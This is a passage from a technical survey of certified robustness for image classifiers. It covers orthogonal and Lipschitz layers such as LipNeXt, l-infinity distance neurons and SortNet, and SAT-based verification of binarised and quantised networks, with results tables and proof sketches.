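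Anil and colleagues measured the difference by training networks to reproduce cones of slope 1, where a perfect result scores 1. With 512 inputs and seven layers, ReLU scored 0.49 and MaxMin 0.88. Sorting all the neurons in a layer instead of pairs scored 1.00, although such networks are often harder to train. A classifier doesn't need the maximum slope everywhere, but on MNIST, with a limit of 10, even the steepest slopes in a ReLU network were closer to 8, while those in the sorting network were much closer to 10.

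### LipNeXt: training on the orthogonal matrices themselves

The constructions above recompute W from θ in every training step and pass gradients through that calculation. LipNeXt has no θ. Hu and colleagues train the orthogonal matrix X directly and choose each step so that it stays orthogonal. If G is the gradient of the loss, an ordinary step would replace X by X − ηG, where η is the step size. LipNeXt instead uses the skew-symmetric part of XᵀG, called A here, and multiplies:

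X ← X · exp(−ηA).

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so the new X is too. Computing the exponential exactly at every step would take too long, but large networks need small steps, for which a few terms of the series are enough. If the Frobenius norm of ηA is below 0.05, LipNeXt stops after the squared term, and the first omitted term is at most 0.00002. Larger steps get one or two more terms, and only steps of size 1 or above need the full exponential. An update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications.

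These small errors accumulate, so at the end of every epoch LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. It also stabilises training by averaging the weights with earlier ones. Plain averaging would break orthogonality (the average of I and −I is zero), so LipNeXt returns to the earlier matrix and applies half of the steps taken since. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 72/255, certified accuracy fell from 58.8% to 57.2% without the end-of-epoch correction and to 57.8% without the averaging.

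### Shifts instead of convolutions

Brau and colleagues know of no comparable update rule for convolution kernels, and LipNeXt doesn't use such kernels. In each block, an orthogonal matrix R mixes the channels at every pixel. The block then shifts a sixteenth of the channels one pixel left, a sixteenth right, a sixteenth up and a sixteenth down. Values shifted past one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. The block then applies Rᵀ to reverse the mixing, followed by a second orthogonal matrix and the activation. Stacked blocks can combine information from distant pixels, as ordinary convolutions do.

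Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about convolutions that treat each channel separately and wrap around at the edges. According to the theorem, such a convolution preserves all distances if and only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, reverses its sign.

The reason is easiest to see in one dimension. To preserve distances, a convolution must be an orthogonal matrix, so its columns, which are shifted copies of the kernel, must be perpendicular to each other. If the kernel had several non-zero entries, two of these copies would overlap only where the first non-zero entry of one meets the last non-zero entry of the other. Their dot product would be the product of these two entries, which isn't zero, so the copies wouldn't be perpendicular.

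This argument requires an image large enough that the copies don't meet again on the other side. Hu and colleagues state the theorem for kernels of any size, which is slightly too general. On a 2 × 2 pixel image, the kernel with rows (½, ½) and (½, −½) preserves all distances but has four non-zero entries. For a 3 × 3 kernel, the theorem holds on images of at least 5 × 5 pixels, so the exception doesn't affect the design. The theorem also doesn't rule out orthogonal convolutions that mix channels, such as SOC.

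Without any shifts, LipNeXt's standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting all the channels instead of a quarter gave 79.0%, perhaps because the network then loses information about where features were. LipNeXt also adds a trainable value to each pixel position at the start of every block, which raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Its activation function, which takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged, did slightly better than MaxMin.

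### Accuracy and scale

The next table compares results that Hu and colleagues report for networks trained on CIFAR-10 without additional images. SLL networks use residual layers with an AOL-style rescaling. LiResNet estimates each block's Lipschitz constant with the power method and penalises the product of these estimates, instead of forcing its layers to be orthogonal.

| Network | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
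|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, small | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
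| LipNeXt, large | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

At a similar size, LipNeXt matches BRONet's standard accuracy and certifies more images at every radius. AOL and SLL both certify more images than LipNeXt at 108/255, but their standard accuracy is at least eight points lower. The ordinary seven-layer network in CTBench reached 91.27% with standard training, about six points above even the large LipNeXt. With generated images added to the training data, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% standard accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255.

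On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the radii 36/255 and 1. Each cell with two figures gives standard accuracy first and certified accuracy second. The times are for a machine with eight H100 GPUs.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Minutes per epoch | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 5.3 | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
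| BRONet | 86 million | No | 10.5 | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | – | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 8.9 | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 17.8 | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

The billion-parameter LipNeXt trains faster than a BRONet less than a tenth of its size. Part of the speed comes from 16-bit arithmetic, which sometimes caused overflows in LiResNet. Brau and colleagues point out that the Lipschitz constant of 1 then depends on the precision of the whole calculation. The gain in certified accuracy is smaller. At a radius of 36/255, the largest LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of the BRONet trained with generated images, and it has 23 times as many parameters.

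Unconstrained networks are still far more accurate on ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 with about 26 million parameters reaches roughly 76%, 19 points more than the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt.

Hu and colleagues widened a 32-layer LipNeXt in steps that each doubled its parameter count, from 64 million to one billion. On 400 of the ImageNet classes at radius 1, each step added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy. Adding layers helped less, and certified accuracy stopped rising beyond 64 layers.

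### Why these networks lose accuracy

With two classes, a Lipschitz limit doesn't exclude any classifier. For any decision boundary, however complicated, let g(x) be the distance from x to the boundary, with a minus sign on one side. Moving x by some distance can't change g by more than that distance, so g is 1-Lipschitz. The sign of g gives the same decisions as the original classifier, and |g(x)| is exactly the radius around x within which the decision is stable.

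The limits on individual layers can still exclude functions like g, as they do in plain ReLU networks. Anil and colleagues proved that MaxMin networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output, but their proof assumes a limit on the sum of the absolute weights in each row of each weight matrix. They left open whether the same result holds when the spectral norm is limited instead, as it is in most l2-certified networks.

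Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, prove a similar result for residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input. The layers have the form

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with ‖W‖₂ ≤ 1 and τ between 0 and 2,

which is always 1-Lipschitz. If W is the single row (−1, 1)/√2, b is 0 and τ is 2, the layer maps (x₁, x₂) to the larger and the smaller of the two numbers. It is therefore exactly MaxMin, built from one ReLU. The direct path from input to output preserves what the ReLU alone would lose.

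Every continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minimums of linear functions, so a network whose layers compute linear functions, maximums and minimums can represent it. In one version of the theorem, each layer needs only three more neurons than the network has inputs. The network passes the input from layer to layer and processes the linear pieces one at a time, updating a running minimum and a running maximum. The number of layers grows with the number of pieces, and the theorem sets no upper limit on it.

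The theorems don't fully cover the networks used in practice. Murari and colleagues point out that existing residual designs also limit the norm of the first layer, a limit their proof for those designs doesn't allow. The fixed-width version has explicit limits on every layer, but it needs extra linear layers and covers only networks with one output.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that layer-by-layer limits reduce accuracy. In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) limit the Lipschitz constant of a whole residual block with several inner layers, to give those layers more freedom. They report gains of 3 to 13% over SLL layers on 121 small datasets, though these contain tables rather than images.

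The way an orthogonal layer is constructed seems to matter little. Hu and colleagues reproduce a comparison of seven Lipschitz backbones trained on CIFAR-10 with generated images. Standard accuracy varied by only 1.8 points, from 85.4% for a Cholesky-based layer to 87.2% for BRO, and Cayley was half a point behind BRO. Cayley is seven points behind BRONet in the table of networks trained without generated images, so most of that gap must come from other differences in design and training.

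Hu and colleagues blame underfitting, meaning that the networks are too small to fit even their training data. The steady gains on ImageNet support this view, as do the results on CIFAR-100, where going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised LipNeXt's standard accuracy from 53.3% to 57.4% and its certified accuracy at every radius. But on CIFAR-10, the same increase in size lowered certified accuracy at 72/255 and 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Adding generated images to the training data then raised the large network's certified accuracy at 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%. On a small dataset, the amount of data evidently limits certified accuracy as well as the size of the network does. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

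The loss function is the third explanation. An ordinary network can bring the cross-entropy loss close to zero by scaling up its scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't. Its loss stays well above zero even on images it classifies correctly, so training keeps widening margins that are already sufficient, which hurts performance on harder images. Designers control this with two settings. They subtract an offset, typically √2·L·ε, from the correct class's score, so that this class must outscore the others by enough to certify radius ε. They also divide all the scores by a temperature. Raising it improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers standard accuracy. The temperature was introduced with AOL for this purpose, and it may explain AOL's unusual results better than the network's layers do. BRONet's loss instead gives less weight to images whose margins already exceed the target.

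On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has a standard accuracy of 57.0% when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. The architecture and its Lipschitz limit are the same in both cases, so the 16-point difference must come from the training settings. For LiResNet, with 51 million parameters, the same change in radius lowers accuracy by 27 points, which suggests that larger networks lose less accuracy when trained for wide margins.

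## Networks built from distance neurons

Orthogonal layers guarantee little when every coordinate of the input may change. If all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image move by 8/255, the change has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, four times the largest of the usual l2 test radii. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports that BRONet, an l2-certified network, withstood attacks that could change every value by up to 8/255 on only 21.0% of test images, so no verifier could certify it on more than that.

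*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2021) proposes a neuron designed for limits on how much each input coordinate can change. Bohang Zhang of Peking University is also first author of the two papers that developed the idea further.

### The neuron and its certificate

A distance neuron has a weight vector w and a bias b. Its output is

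u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the largest difference between a coordinate of the input and the matching weight, plus the bias. This is already non-linear, so the network needs no activation function. The last layer has one neuron per class, and the class score is minus the neuron's output, so an input close to a class's weights gets a high score for that class.

The proof that such a network is 1-Lipschitz takes two lines:

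1. By the triangle inequality, |u(x′) − u(x)| ≤ ‖x′ − x‖∞.
2. No neuron in a layer therefore changes by more than the largest change in the layer's input, and the same holds for any stack of layers.

The second line holds only when distance is measured as the largest difference in any coordinate. With Euclidean distance, if the outputs of n neurons each change by r, the layer's output could change by √n·r.

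If no coordinate of the input changes by more than r, the top score can fall by at most r and the second-highest score can rise by at most r. The prediction therefore cannot change if r is less than half the margin between the two scores.

Suppose the neuron for class A has weights (0.1, 0.9), the neuron for class B has weights (0.8, 0.3), and both biases are zero. For the input (0.2, 0.7), the largest coordinate difference is 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, so the scores are −0.2 and −0.6. The margin is 0.4, and the certified radius is half of that, 0.2. No larger radius could be certified, because the point (0.4, 0.5) is 0.2 away from the input and equally far from both weight vectors.

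### What ordinary Lipschitz layers can't certify

A linear neuron is also 1-Lipschitz under per-coordinate changes if the absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that networks of such neurons, with any 1-Lipschitz activation applied to each neuron separately, can have tiny margins even on very simple tasks.

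Their theorem concerns functions, such as AND, OR and majority voting, that take d inputs of 0 or 1 and return 0 or 1 depending only on how many inputs are 1. For every such function that isn't constant, there is a set of labelled points on which no network of this kind, of any size, certifies a radius above 1/(2d) at every point. Yet any two different points with 0/1 coordinates are a distance of 1 apart, so a classifier that picks the class of the nearest labelled point is robust up to a radius of ½.

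The argument is simplest for OR, where it pairs the all-zero point with each of the d points that contain a single 1. Within pair i, a first-layer neuron's output changes by at most |wᵢ|, so its changes over all d pairs add up to at most 1. A neuron in the next layer combines these outputs with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, so its changes also add up to at most 1, and the same holds for every layer up to the class scores. With two classes, the combined total is at most 2, so in at least one pair the two scores together change by at most 2/d. The points in this pair belong to different classes, so their margins add up to at most 2/d. At least one margin is therefore at most 1/d, which certifies a radius of at most 1/(2d).

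With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the limit is about 0.0006, far below the usual test radii of 0.1 and 0.3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this limit is why such networks do badly on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Their explanation is plausible but not proved, since the digit in an image isn't determined by the number of white pixels.

The theorem also limits only the robustness that can be proved from the margin. Shrinking the weights and biases of an ordinary ReLU network in the right proportions makes it satisfy the constraint without changing any decision, but it also shrinks the margins. The network may still be robust, and a different verifier might prove it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limit would probably not apply if designers bounded the Lipschitz constant more carefully than layer by layer, though certification would then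 take longer.

A second theorem shows that when a network of this kind is used to compute the maximum of d numbers between 0 and 1, for d of at least 2, it is wrong by at least ½ − 1/(2d) at some point. Always answering ½ is wrong by at most ½. Using the absolute value as the activation preserves the length of gradients but doesn't help. In l2 networks, 45-degree rotations turn it into MaxMin, but those rotations aren't allowed here because each of their rows contains two entries whose sizes, 1/√2 each, sum to about 1.41.

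### How a maximum avoids the limit

A distance neuron with zero weights and zero bias outputs the maximum of its inputs if they all lie between 0 and 1, so it computes OR on 0/1 inputs. Two neurons in a second layer then take this maximum, t, and compute |t − 0| and |t − 1|. The scores for "false" and "true" are the negatives of these distances, −t and t − 1. At every 0/1 point one score is 0 and the other is −1, so the margin is 1 and the certified radius is ½. Zhang and colleagues prove that two layers of distance neurons can compute every function from 0/1 inputs to a 0/1 output.

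MaxMin networks can also compute maximums, but only of two numbers at a time. They need more than ten layers to approximate the maximum of 784 pixels, and earlier researchers had trained them with at most four layers because deeper ones were hard to optimise. On MNIST, a MaxMin network with 97.0% standard accuracy had a certified accuracy of 79.0% at a radius of 0.1 and 2.0% at 0.3.

Distance networks can also fit real training data robustly. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, build a two-layer network with one hidden neuron per training image, which measures the input's distance to that image. The output neuron for each class compares these distances with a large constant C for images of that class and with 0 for all others. It takes the largest difference, which is C minus the distance to the nearest image of the class.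 Adding a bias of −C leaves the negative of that distance, so the class with the highest output is the class of the nearest training image, and the network predicts it.

This network has 100% certified accuracy on the training images at radius r if images of different classes are always more than 2r apart. On CIFAR-10, that holds for r up to about 0.106, more than three times the test radius of 8/255. The network needs 50,000 hidden neurons for CIFAR-10, far fewer than the general construction for interval bounds. Like that construction, it doesn't guarantee accuracy on new images.

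### Training through a maximum

The output of a distance neuron depends only on the coordinate with the largest difference, so the gradient is zero for every other weight. In a layer with 5,120 inputs, each image adjusts one weight per neuron. Zhang and colleagues therefore train with the distance

‖x − w‖ₚ = (Σ |xᵢ − wᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

which approaches the largest difference as p grows. They start at p = 8 and raise p to 1,000 during training. If the two largest differences are 1 and 0.9, the second weight's gradient is almost half as large as the first one's at p = 8. At p = 1,000, it is practically zero.

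With these p-norm neurons, the network is no longer 1-Lipschitz, because a layer with d inputs can stretch distances by a factor of up to d^(1/p). For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network at p = 8, these factors multiply to about 568, and measurements suggested that the network's actual Lipschitz constant wasn't far below this.

The original training used the hinge loss, max(θ − m, 0), where m is the margin of the correct class. This loss is zero once the margin reaches θ. A threshold of 2ε would be enough for a 1-Lipschitz network, but early in training an image can reach it while still lying very close to the decision boundary. The margins then shrink sharply as p rises, and by that point the gradients are too sparse to restore them. In practice, θ had to be 80/255, five times the theoretical value. Only 1.62% of training images ended up with a margin above that, so training in effect maximised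 the average margin, regardless of the radius ε.

The later paper keeps the network and changes the loss to

L = λ · CE(s · scores) + min(max(1 − m/θ, 0), 1),

where CE is the cross-entropy and s is a trainable scale. Cross-entropy keeps widening margins without a threshold, which suits the early phase. Its weight λ falls towards zero as p rises, and the hinge term takes over. The cap of 1 makes this term ignore misclassified images, so that late training concentrates on images it can still make robust.

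At 8/255, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 33.30% to 40.06%, while standard accuracy fell from 56.80% to 54.30%. At 16/255, certified accuracy rose from 19.28% to 29.04%, but standard accuracy fell by 6.5 points. The new loss was easy to tune, since all 20 tested combinations of starting and final values for λ gave more than 39% certified accuracy at 8/255.

### SortNet

A distance neuron uses only the largest difference. SortNet, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022 along with the Boolean-function theorem, sorts all the differences from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum. Sorting is 1-Lipschitz because the k-th largest number in a list can't change by more than the largest change in any number on the list. The neuron is therefore 1-Lipschitz if the absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1.

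Sorting thousands of numbers for every neuron would make training slow, so the practical version fixes the weight of the k-th largest difference at (1 − ρ)ρᵏ⁻¹, for some ρ between 0 and 1. In training, the neuron drops each input with probability ρ and outputs the largest remaining difference. The k-th largest difference is the output if the neuron keeps it and drops the k − 1 larger ones, which happens with probability (1 − ρ)ρᵏ⁻¹. The neuron's average output therefore equals the weighted sum, without any sorting. For the differences 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and ρ = 0.3, this average is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.5 + 0.063 × 0.2 ≈ 0.75. With ρ = 0, SortNet is an ordinary distance network.

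The random omissions resemble dropout, a standard technique for reducing overfitting, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the omissions may have the same benefit. When they trained SortNet and a distance network with the same simple recipe, SortNet had much higher certified accuracy.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table compares networks at a radius of 8/255. The last column gives the time to certify the whole test set on one consumer graphics card. Two of the networks have a small ordinary network, or "head", on top of the distance or sorting layers. The head isn't 1-Lipschitz, so it needs interval bounds.

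| Network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Certification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance network, original training | 56.80% | 36.19% | 33.30% | 1.7 s |
| The same with an ordinary head | 50.80% | 36.51% | 35.42% | 1.7 s |
| Distance network, improved training | 54.30% | 41.84% | 40.06% | 1.7 s |
| SortNet | 54.84% | 41.50% | 40.39% | 8.0 s |
| SortNet with an ordinary head | 54.13% | 41.58% | 39.99% | 8.0 s |
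| ReLU network, IBP training with short warm-up | 48.94% | – | 34.97% | 4.0 s |

Most of the progress came from the new loss. SortNet leads the improved distance network by only 0.33 points, which may not mean much. The distance network's result is the median of eight runs, whereas Zhang and colleagues list SortNet's medians separately from their main results.

The lead over ReLU networks is much larger. The IBP figure in the table comes from interval bounds alone, but even with a complete verifier, the best interval-based networks in CTBench also certify only about 35%. This difference in verification favours the ReLU networks, because half the margin may understate the radius on which a distance network is robust. However, a perfect verifier could add at most 1.1 points to SortNet's certified accuracy, since SortNet classifies only 41.50% of the images correctly under attack.

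The architectures also differ. The distance networks are fully connected and have about 120 million weights, while CTBench uses a seven-layer convolutional network. The experiments therefore don't isolate the effect of the neuron.

No distance network from 2025 or 2026 seems to have improved on these results, and SortNet's 40.39% still appears to be the highest certified accuracy at this radius. AD-CERT, from 2026, reaches 35.84%.

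### Why ordinary layers remain the standard

Distance networks no longer lead at small radii. At 2/255, SortNet with an ordinary head has a standard accuracy of 67.72% and a certified accuracy of 56.94%. MTL-IBP's standard accuracy is 11 points higher, and its certified accuracy is more than seven points higher. Zhang and colleagues expected a weakness here, arguing that networks make little use of the Lipschitz property at a small radius, while the problems with optimisation and generalisation remain.

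ReLU networks also don't need nearly exact interval bounds at a radius of 2/255, so training restricts them less than at 8/255, whereas a distance network has the same Lipschitz limit at every radius.

Distance networks also have difficulty with larger datasets. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, the distance network with the improved loss reached only 12.57% standard and 11.04% certified accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues found that this training method doesn't suit datasets with many classes. The larger of two SortNets reached 25.69% and 18.18%, about ten points below MTL-IBP on both measures. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, the larger SortNet had higher certified accuracy than a CROWN-IBP network (9.54% against 8.73%) but lower standard accuracy (14.79% against 16.23%).

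SortNet trains quickly, so training time isn't the obstacle. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 14 seconds for SortNet and 70 seconds for the IBP network in the table. On the reduced ImageNet, even the larger SortNet trained seven times faster than the CROWN-IBP network.

A more likely obstacle is that these networks treat an image as an unordered list of numbers. Convolutional layers, by contrast, apply the same small set of weights everywhere in the image, so they can detect a pattern learned in one corner when it appears in another. Both later papers call for distance or sorting layers better suited to images, and the 2022 paper specifically mentions convolutional designs. Research on Lipschitz networks has since concentrated on l2 guarantees. Brau and colleagues' table of ten layer constructions contains no distance neurons.

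## Binarised and quantised networks

A binarised neural network restricts every weight and activation to 1 or −1, whereas distance neurons compute with real numbers. This restriction saves memory and energy on phones and embedded devices. It also means the network can be described exactly in Boolean logic, so a satisfiability (SAT) solver can look for counterexamples without relaxation. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) was one of the first papers to take this approach.

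### One neuron by hand

Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, translate a neuron with three inputs and the weights 1, −1 and 1. Batch normalisation subtracts 1 from the weighted sum, multiplies the result by 0.1 and adds 0.1. The neuron outputs 1 if this gives at least zero, and −1 otherwise. The condition for an output of 1 is therefore

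0.1 · (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) + 0.1 ≥ 0, or more simply x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 0.

Three steps turn this into logic:

1. Replace each input by a Boolean variable b that counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, so that x = 2b − 1. The condition becomes b₁ − b₂ + b₃ ≥ ½.
2. Replace −b₂ by (not b₂) − 1, which has the same value. Now b₁ + (not b₂) + b₃ ≥ 1½.
3. The left side is a whole number, so it must be at least 2.

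The neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the statements "b₁", "not b₂" and "b₃" are true. Every neuron in a binarised network becomes a counting constraint of this kind, where the output y is true if and only if at least k of n statements are true.

SAT solvers usually take clauses, which are lists of statements where at least one must be true. The example needs six clauses. Three of them, such as "not y, or b₁, or b₃", prevent any two of the b statements from both being false when y is true. The other three prevent any two from both being true when y is false. This method is impractical for large neurons, since one with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 would need about 10²⁹ clauses just for the case where y is true. Standard encodings therefore add variables that represent a running count, and their size grows in proportion to n times k.

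A second neuron in the same example, with weights −1, −1 and 1, has a threshold of 0. It always outputs 1, so the solver can treat it as a constant, much like a stable ReLU.

A robustness query adds constraints that limit the inputs to the permitted ones and require some wrong class to outscore the correct one. Any solution the solver finds is a counterexample.

### Designing the network for the solver

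Early verifiers for binarised networks were slower than those for real-valued ones. Narodytska and colleagues attribute this partly to binarised weights never being zero, which means every constraint on a neuron involves all of its inputs.

The "if and only if" also makes it harder for the solver to infer values. Suppose b₁ is false in the example. If y were already set to true, the solver could infer that b₂ is false and b₃ is true. While y is unset, it can infer nothing and has to guess the value of another variable.

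Their remedy is to allow a third weight value, zero. During training, a weight becomes zero if the magnitude of its underlying real value is below a threshold, and its input then drops out of the constraint. They report speed-ups of more than 10 to 20 times over earlier work. Queries that estimate what share of the permitted inputs violates a property also run faster. Tools for real-valued networks rarely support such queries.

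In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed both the solver and the training. Their solver, MiniSatCS, keeps the counting constraints instead of translating them into clauses. For each constraint, it counts how many statements are known to be true or false. It can fix y as soon as the counts determine it, or fix the remaining statements once y and enough of the others are known. This made verification more than 100 times faster than with an unmodified solver.

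Jia and Rinard also found that zero weights do little to speed up verification when too few of them are in the convolutional layers. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, thresholding set 84% of the weights in the large fully connected layer to zero, but only 16% and 40% in the two convolutional layers. A convolutional layer reuses each weight across the image, so each nonzero weight adds a term to many constraints. Their method, BinMask, trains two numbers for each connection, one that sets the weight's sign and one that determines whether the weight is zero. BinMask set about 90% of the weights in both convolutional layers to zero. The mean solving time on 40 test images fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, while standard accuracy fell from 97.59% to 97.35%.

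For larger networks, they added a penalty on the thresholds of the counting constraints. Each constraint can be written as "at most b of these n statements are true", and the penalty applies to values of b above 5. A small b lets the solver settle the constraint after only a few statements are known to be true. It also makes the neuron's output easier to predict, which is hardest when the threshold is near half the number of inputs.

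This step reduces accuracy much more than BinMask does. On an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, it cut the average bound from 148 to 2.7 and the mean solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005 seconds, but lowered standard accuracy by 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it cut the solving time from 206 seconds to 0.009 seconds, but standard accuracy fell from 53.91% to 35.17%, while accuracy under attack rose from 15.32% to 24.69%.

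### What binarisation costs

Jia and Rinard compared their networks with the real-valued ones that Xiao and colleagues had trained for stable ReLUs, using the same two layouts. Each accuracy cell gives standard accuracy first and certified accuracy second. The times are averages per image and include the time to build the constraints.

| Setting | Layout | Binarised | Time | Real-valued | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
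| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 97.44% / 89.29% | 0.02 s | 98.68% / 94.33% | 5.5 s |
| | Large | 97.46% / 91.68% | 0.11 s | 98.95% / 95.6% | 157 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 94.31% / 66.42% | 0.01 s | 97.33% / 80.68% | 7.1 s |
| | Large | 96.36% / 77.59% | 0.12 s | 97.54% / 59.6% | 204 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 46.58% / 26.13% | 0.03 s | 61.12% / 45.93% | 66 s |
| | Large | 47.35% / 30.49% | 0.18 s | 61.41% / 41.4% | 366 s |
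| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 37.75% / 18.93% | 0.03 s | 40.45% / 20.27% | 61 s |
| | Large | 35.00% / 22.55% | 0.18 s | 42.81% / 19.8% | 422 s |

Verification was between 338 and 2,441 times faster for the binarised networks, and no query timed out. Building the constraints is quick because it takes only one pass through the weights, and the same constraints can be reused for every image. The MILP verifier has to compute new bounds for each image.

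The certified accuracies of binarised and real-valued networks are within three points of each other only on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so Jia and Rinard overstate the similarity when they call them comparable in most cases. At 2/255, the binarised networks are 11 and 20 points behind. Their largest lead, 18 points on MNIST at ε = 0.3, arose because the verifier timed out on 24.1% of the images for the real-valued network.

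Real-valued networks have also improved since then. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the larger MTL-IBP network in CTBench has more than twice the certified accuracy of the best binarised network in the table. The speed comparison is dated too, because it uses a verifier from 2018.

Since the solver finished every query, certified accuracy in these experiments is the true share of images on which the network is correct and robust. Comparing it with accuracy under attack therefore shows how many counterexamples the attack missed. Because the sign function is flat almost everywhere, gradient-based training and attacks have to substitute another slope. With a common substitute, a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 withstood attacks on 22.79% of images but was actually robust on only 11.13%. Jia and Rinard then used a substitute whose steepness they readjusted every epoch to make the attack as strong as possible,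 and they also trained on counterexamples the solver had found. Accuracy under attack rose to 26.41% and certified accuracy to 22.55%.

### Why low precision isn't easier by itself

Binarised networks are uncommon in practice. Deployed networks are more often quantised to a few bits, typically eight. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, describe a layer of such a network as computing a weighted sum of integers, dividing it by a power of two and rounding down, then clipping the result to the range from 0 to 2ᴺ − 1.

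The usual verification methods for real-valued networks are either unsound or incomplete on quantised networks. Suppose one layer halves an integer x and rounds down, and a later layer subtracts twice that value from x. Over the real numbers the output is always 0, but in the quantised network it is 1 for every odd x. A relaxation of the real-valued network contains only the output 0, so a verifier that uses it can "prove" a property that the quantised network violates. Widening the bounds to allow for rounding restores soundness, but the verifier is then incomplete.

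The second problem is that splitting a quantised activation into its pieces could produce many more cases than splitting a ReLU. An N-bit activation is a step function with up to 2ᴺ levels, so eight bits could produce 256 cases per neuron instead of two.

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantised networks exactly, bit by bit, is PSPACE-hard. Their specifications are bit-vector formulas, which can apply "and", "or" and "not" to each bit of the outputs separately. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

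The proof uses statements such as "for every a there is a b such that exactly one of them is true". One output of the network is the constant 01, which lists the two possible values of a. Another output has two free bits, which give the choice of b for each value of a. The specification tests "exactly one is true" on both bit positions at once and requires the result 11. The choice b = 10 satisfies it, so the statement is true. With 30 "for every" variables, the numbers need 2³⁰ bits, or about a billion, but writing this width in the query takes only ten digits.

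Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, argue that the PSPACE-hardness result for quantised networks has been widely misunderstood. They prove that verification is NP-complete if the weights are already stored in the given number format, even with bit-vector specifications. A counterexample is then an input of modest length that can be checked by running the network. PSPACE-hardness requires both a specification about individual bits and a number format whose width is given separately from the network. The hardness therefore comes from enormous precision, not low precision. With linear specifications, which are enough for robustness, they find the problem NP-complete in every version they consider.

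In the worst case, a quantised network is as hard to verify as a real-valued ReLU network. Rounding the weights can't remove this difficulty, because the networks that encode 3-SAT formulas need only simple weights such as 1 and ½, which even coarse number formats can represent.

Solvers for quantised networks have handled only small ones. Henzinger and colleagues verified a 6-bit MNIST classifier with 52,650 parameters. They used interval bounds to remove cases that a neuron could never reach, allocated only as many bits as each value needed, and reused repeated multiplications. At the smallest of four radii, their method solved all 99 queries, while the best earlier encoding solved 92. At the largest, their method solved 54 of 97 and the earlier encoding solved one. Removing unreachable cases helped most, since without that step the method solved only 88 queries across all radii, down from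 318.

### Proofs about the arithmetic that runs

Another advantage of discrete networks is that a proof can cover exactly what the hardware computes. Computers round the result of almost every floating-point operation, so even (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ. According to Henzinger and colleagues, Jia and Rinard exploited such differences to build adversarial inputs for a network that a verifier had certified as robust.

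*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a single activation function, SoftSign, defined as x/(|x| + 1). Over the real numbers, a larger input never gives a smaller output. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994.

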